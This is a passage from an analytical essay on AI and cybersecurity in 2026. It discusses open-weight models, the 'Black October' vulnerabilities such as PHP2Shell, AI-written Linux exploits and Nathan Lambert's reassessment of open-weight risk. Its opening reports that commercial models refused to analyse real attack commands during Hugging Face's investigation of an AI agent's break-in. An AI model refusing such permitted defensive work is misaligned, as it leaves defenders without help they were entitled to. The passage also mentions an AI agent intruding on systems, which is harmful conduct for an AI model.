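Some defenders also lacked access to the best closed models. Commey describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an AI agent in July 2026. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse real attack commands, so its team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Open-weight models can therefore help defenders whom closed developers turn away or whose requests trigger safeguards.

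Governments appear to expect the window to close. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI-enabled attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies accept that nobody can now limit these capabilities to benign users.

### The autumn's vulnerabilities

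In October 2026 so many critical flaws became public that security specialists called it "Black October". The evidence links their discovery to closed models. PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws in Hacktron's test, came to light in early August, when researchers at the company Calif used OpenAI's models to build exploits, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Z.ai didn't post GLM-5.3's weights until 28 August. Sundararajan's *Black October* says that Google's security company Wiz also found the flaws with in-house models.

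Closed models also found the autumn's flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic reported, for which Claude wrote a working exploit. An unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, at about $1,279 each. The wider surge in vulnerability reports began in April, before any open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites Epoch's count of about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

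The attackers' tools are much harder to identify. Cloudflare's chief executive spoke of millions of attempts on PHP2Shell within a day of its disclosure, but confirmed successes were rare. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes the clearest case, a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in four countries. The researchers who uncovered it saw signs of AI-assisted tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, and they didn't tie it to an open-weight model.

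That absence of evidence is only a weak reason to think open-weight models played little part in the attempts. Attackers can run these models privately, so there might be little public trace even if the models had been behind many of the attempts.

Hacktron suggests that the lag could partly explain why so few attacks succeeded, if exploiting PHP2Shell takes the skill of a leading closed model and most attackers have only open-weight ones. Its test results fit this explanation. If it is right, the flaw would become more dangerous when a better open-weight model comes out, for anyone who hasn't updated by then. However, Hacktron also suggests that attackers hold back because stolen data is hard to sell and they risk prison. Its test can't separate the effects of the two.

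### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, has argued that people exaggerate the danger of open-weight models. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in April 2026, he criticised the reaction to Mythos Preview, though he acknowledged that the case was more nuanced than earlier scares because attacks on computer systems already happen. A few weeks before Black October, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that little had visibly changed in more than a month. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

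Lambert (2026) revisited the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stands by it, but says he is nervous about it and isn't a cybersecurity expert. He concedes that "fine" understates the disruption ahead for anyone who hadn't expected any, since software companies will have to change how they work at considerable expense. He also gives more credit to the AI safety researchers who had described a new period of instability without predicting catastrophe. He still thinks that people are good at muddling through, and that an exploit like Epoch's is only one step towards real harm.

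His original argument has a gap that the reassessment doesn't close. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners, and defenders fixed a great many flaws in that time. A quiet September is therefore only weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had got such a model in April, when Mozilla alone had hundreds of bugs left to fix. Lambert would be right about April only if attackers had been so slow or uninterested that the head start didn't matter, and this autumn's record doesn't show whether they were.
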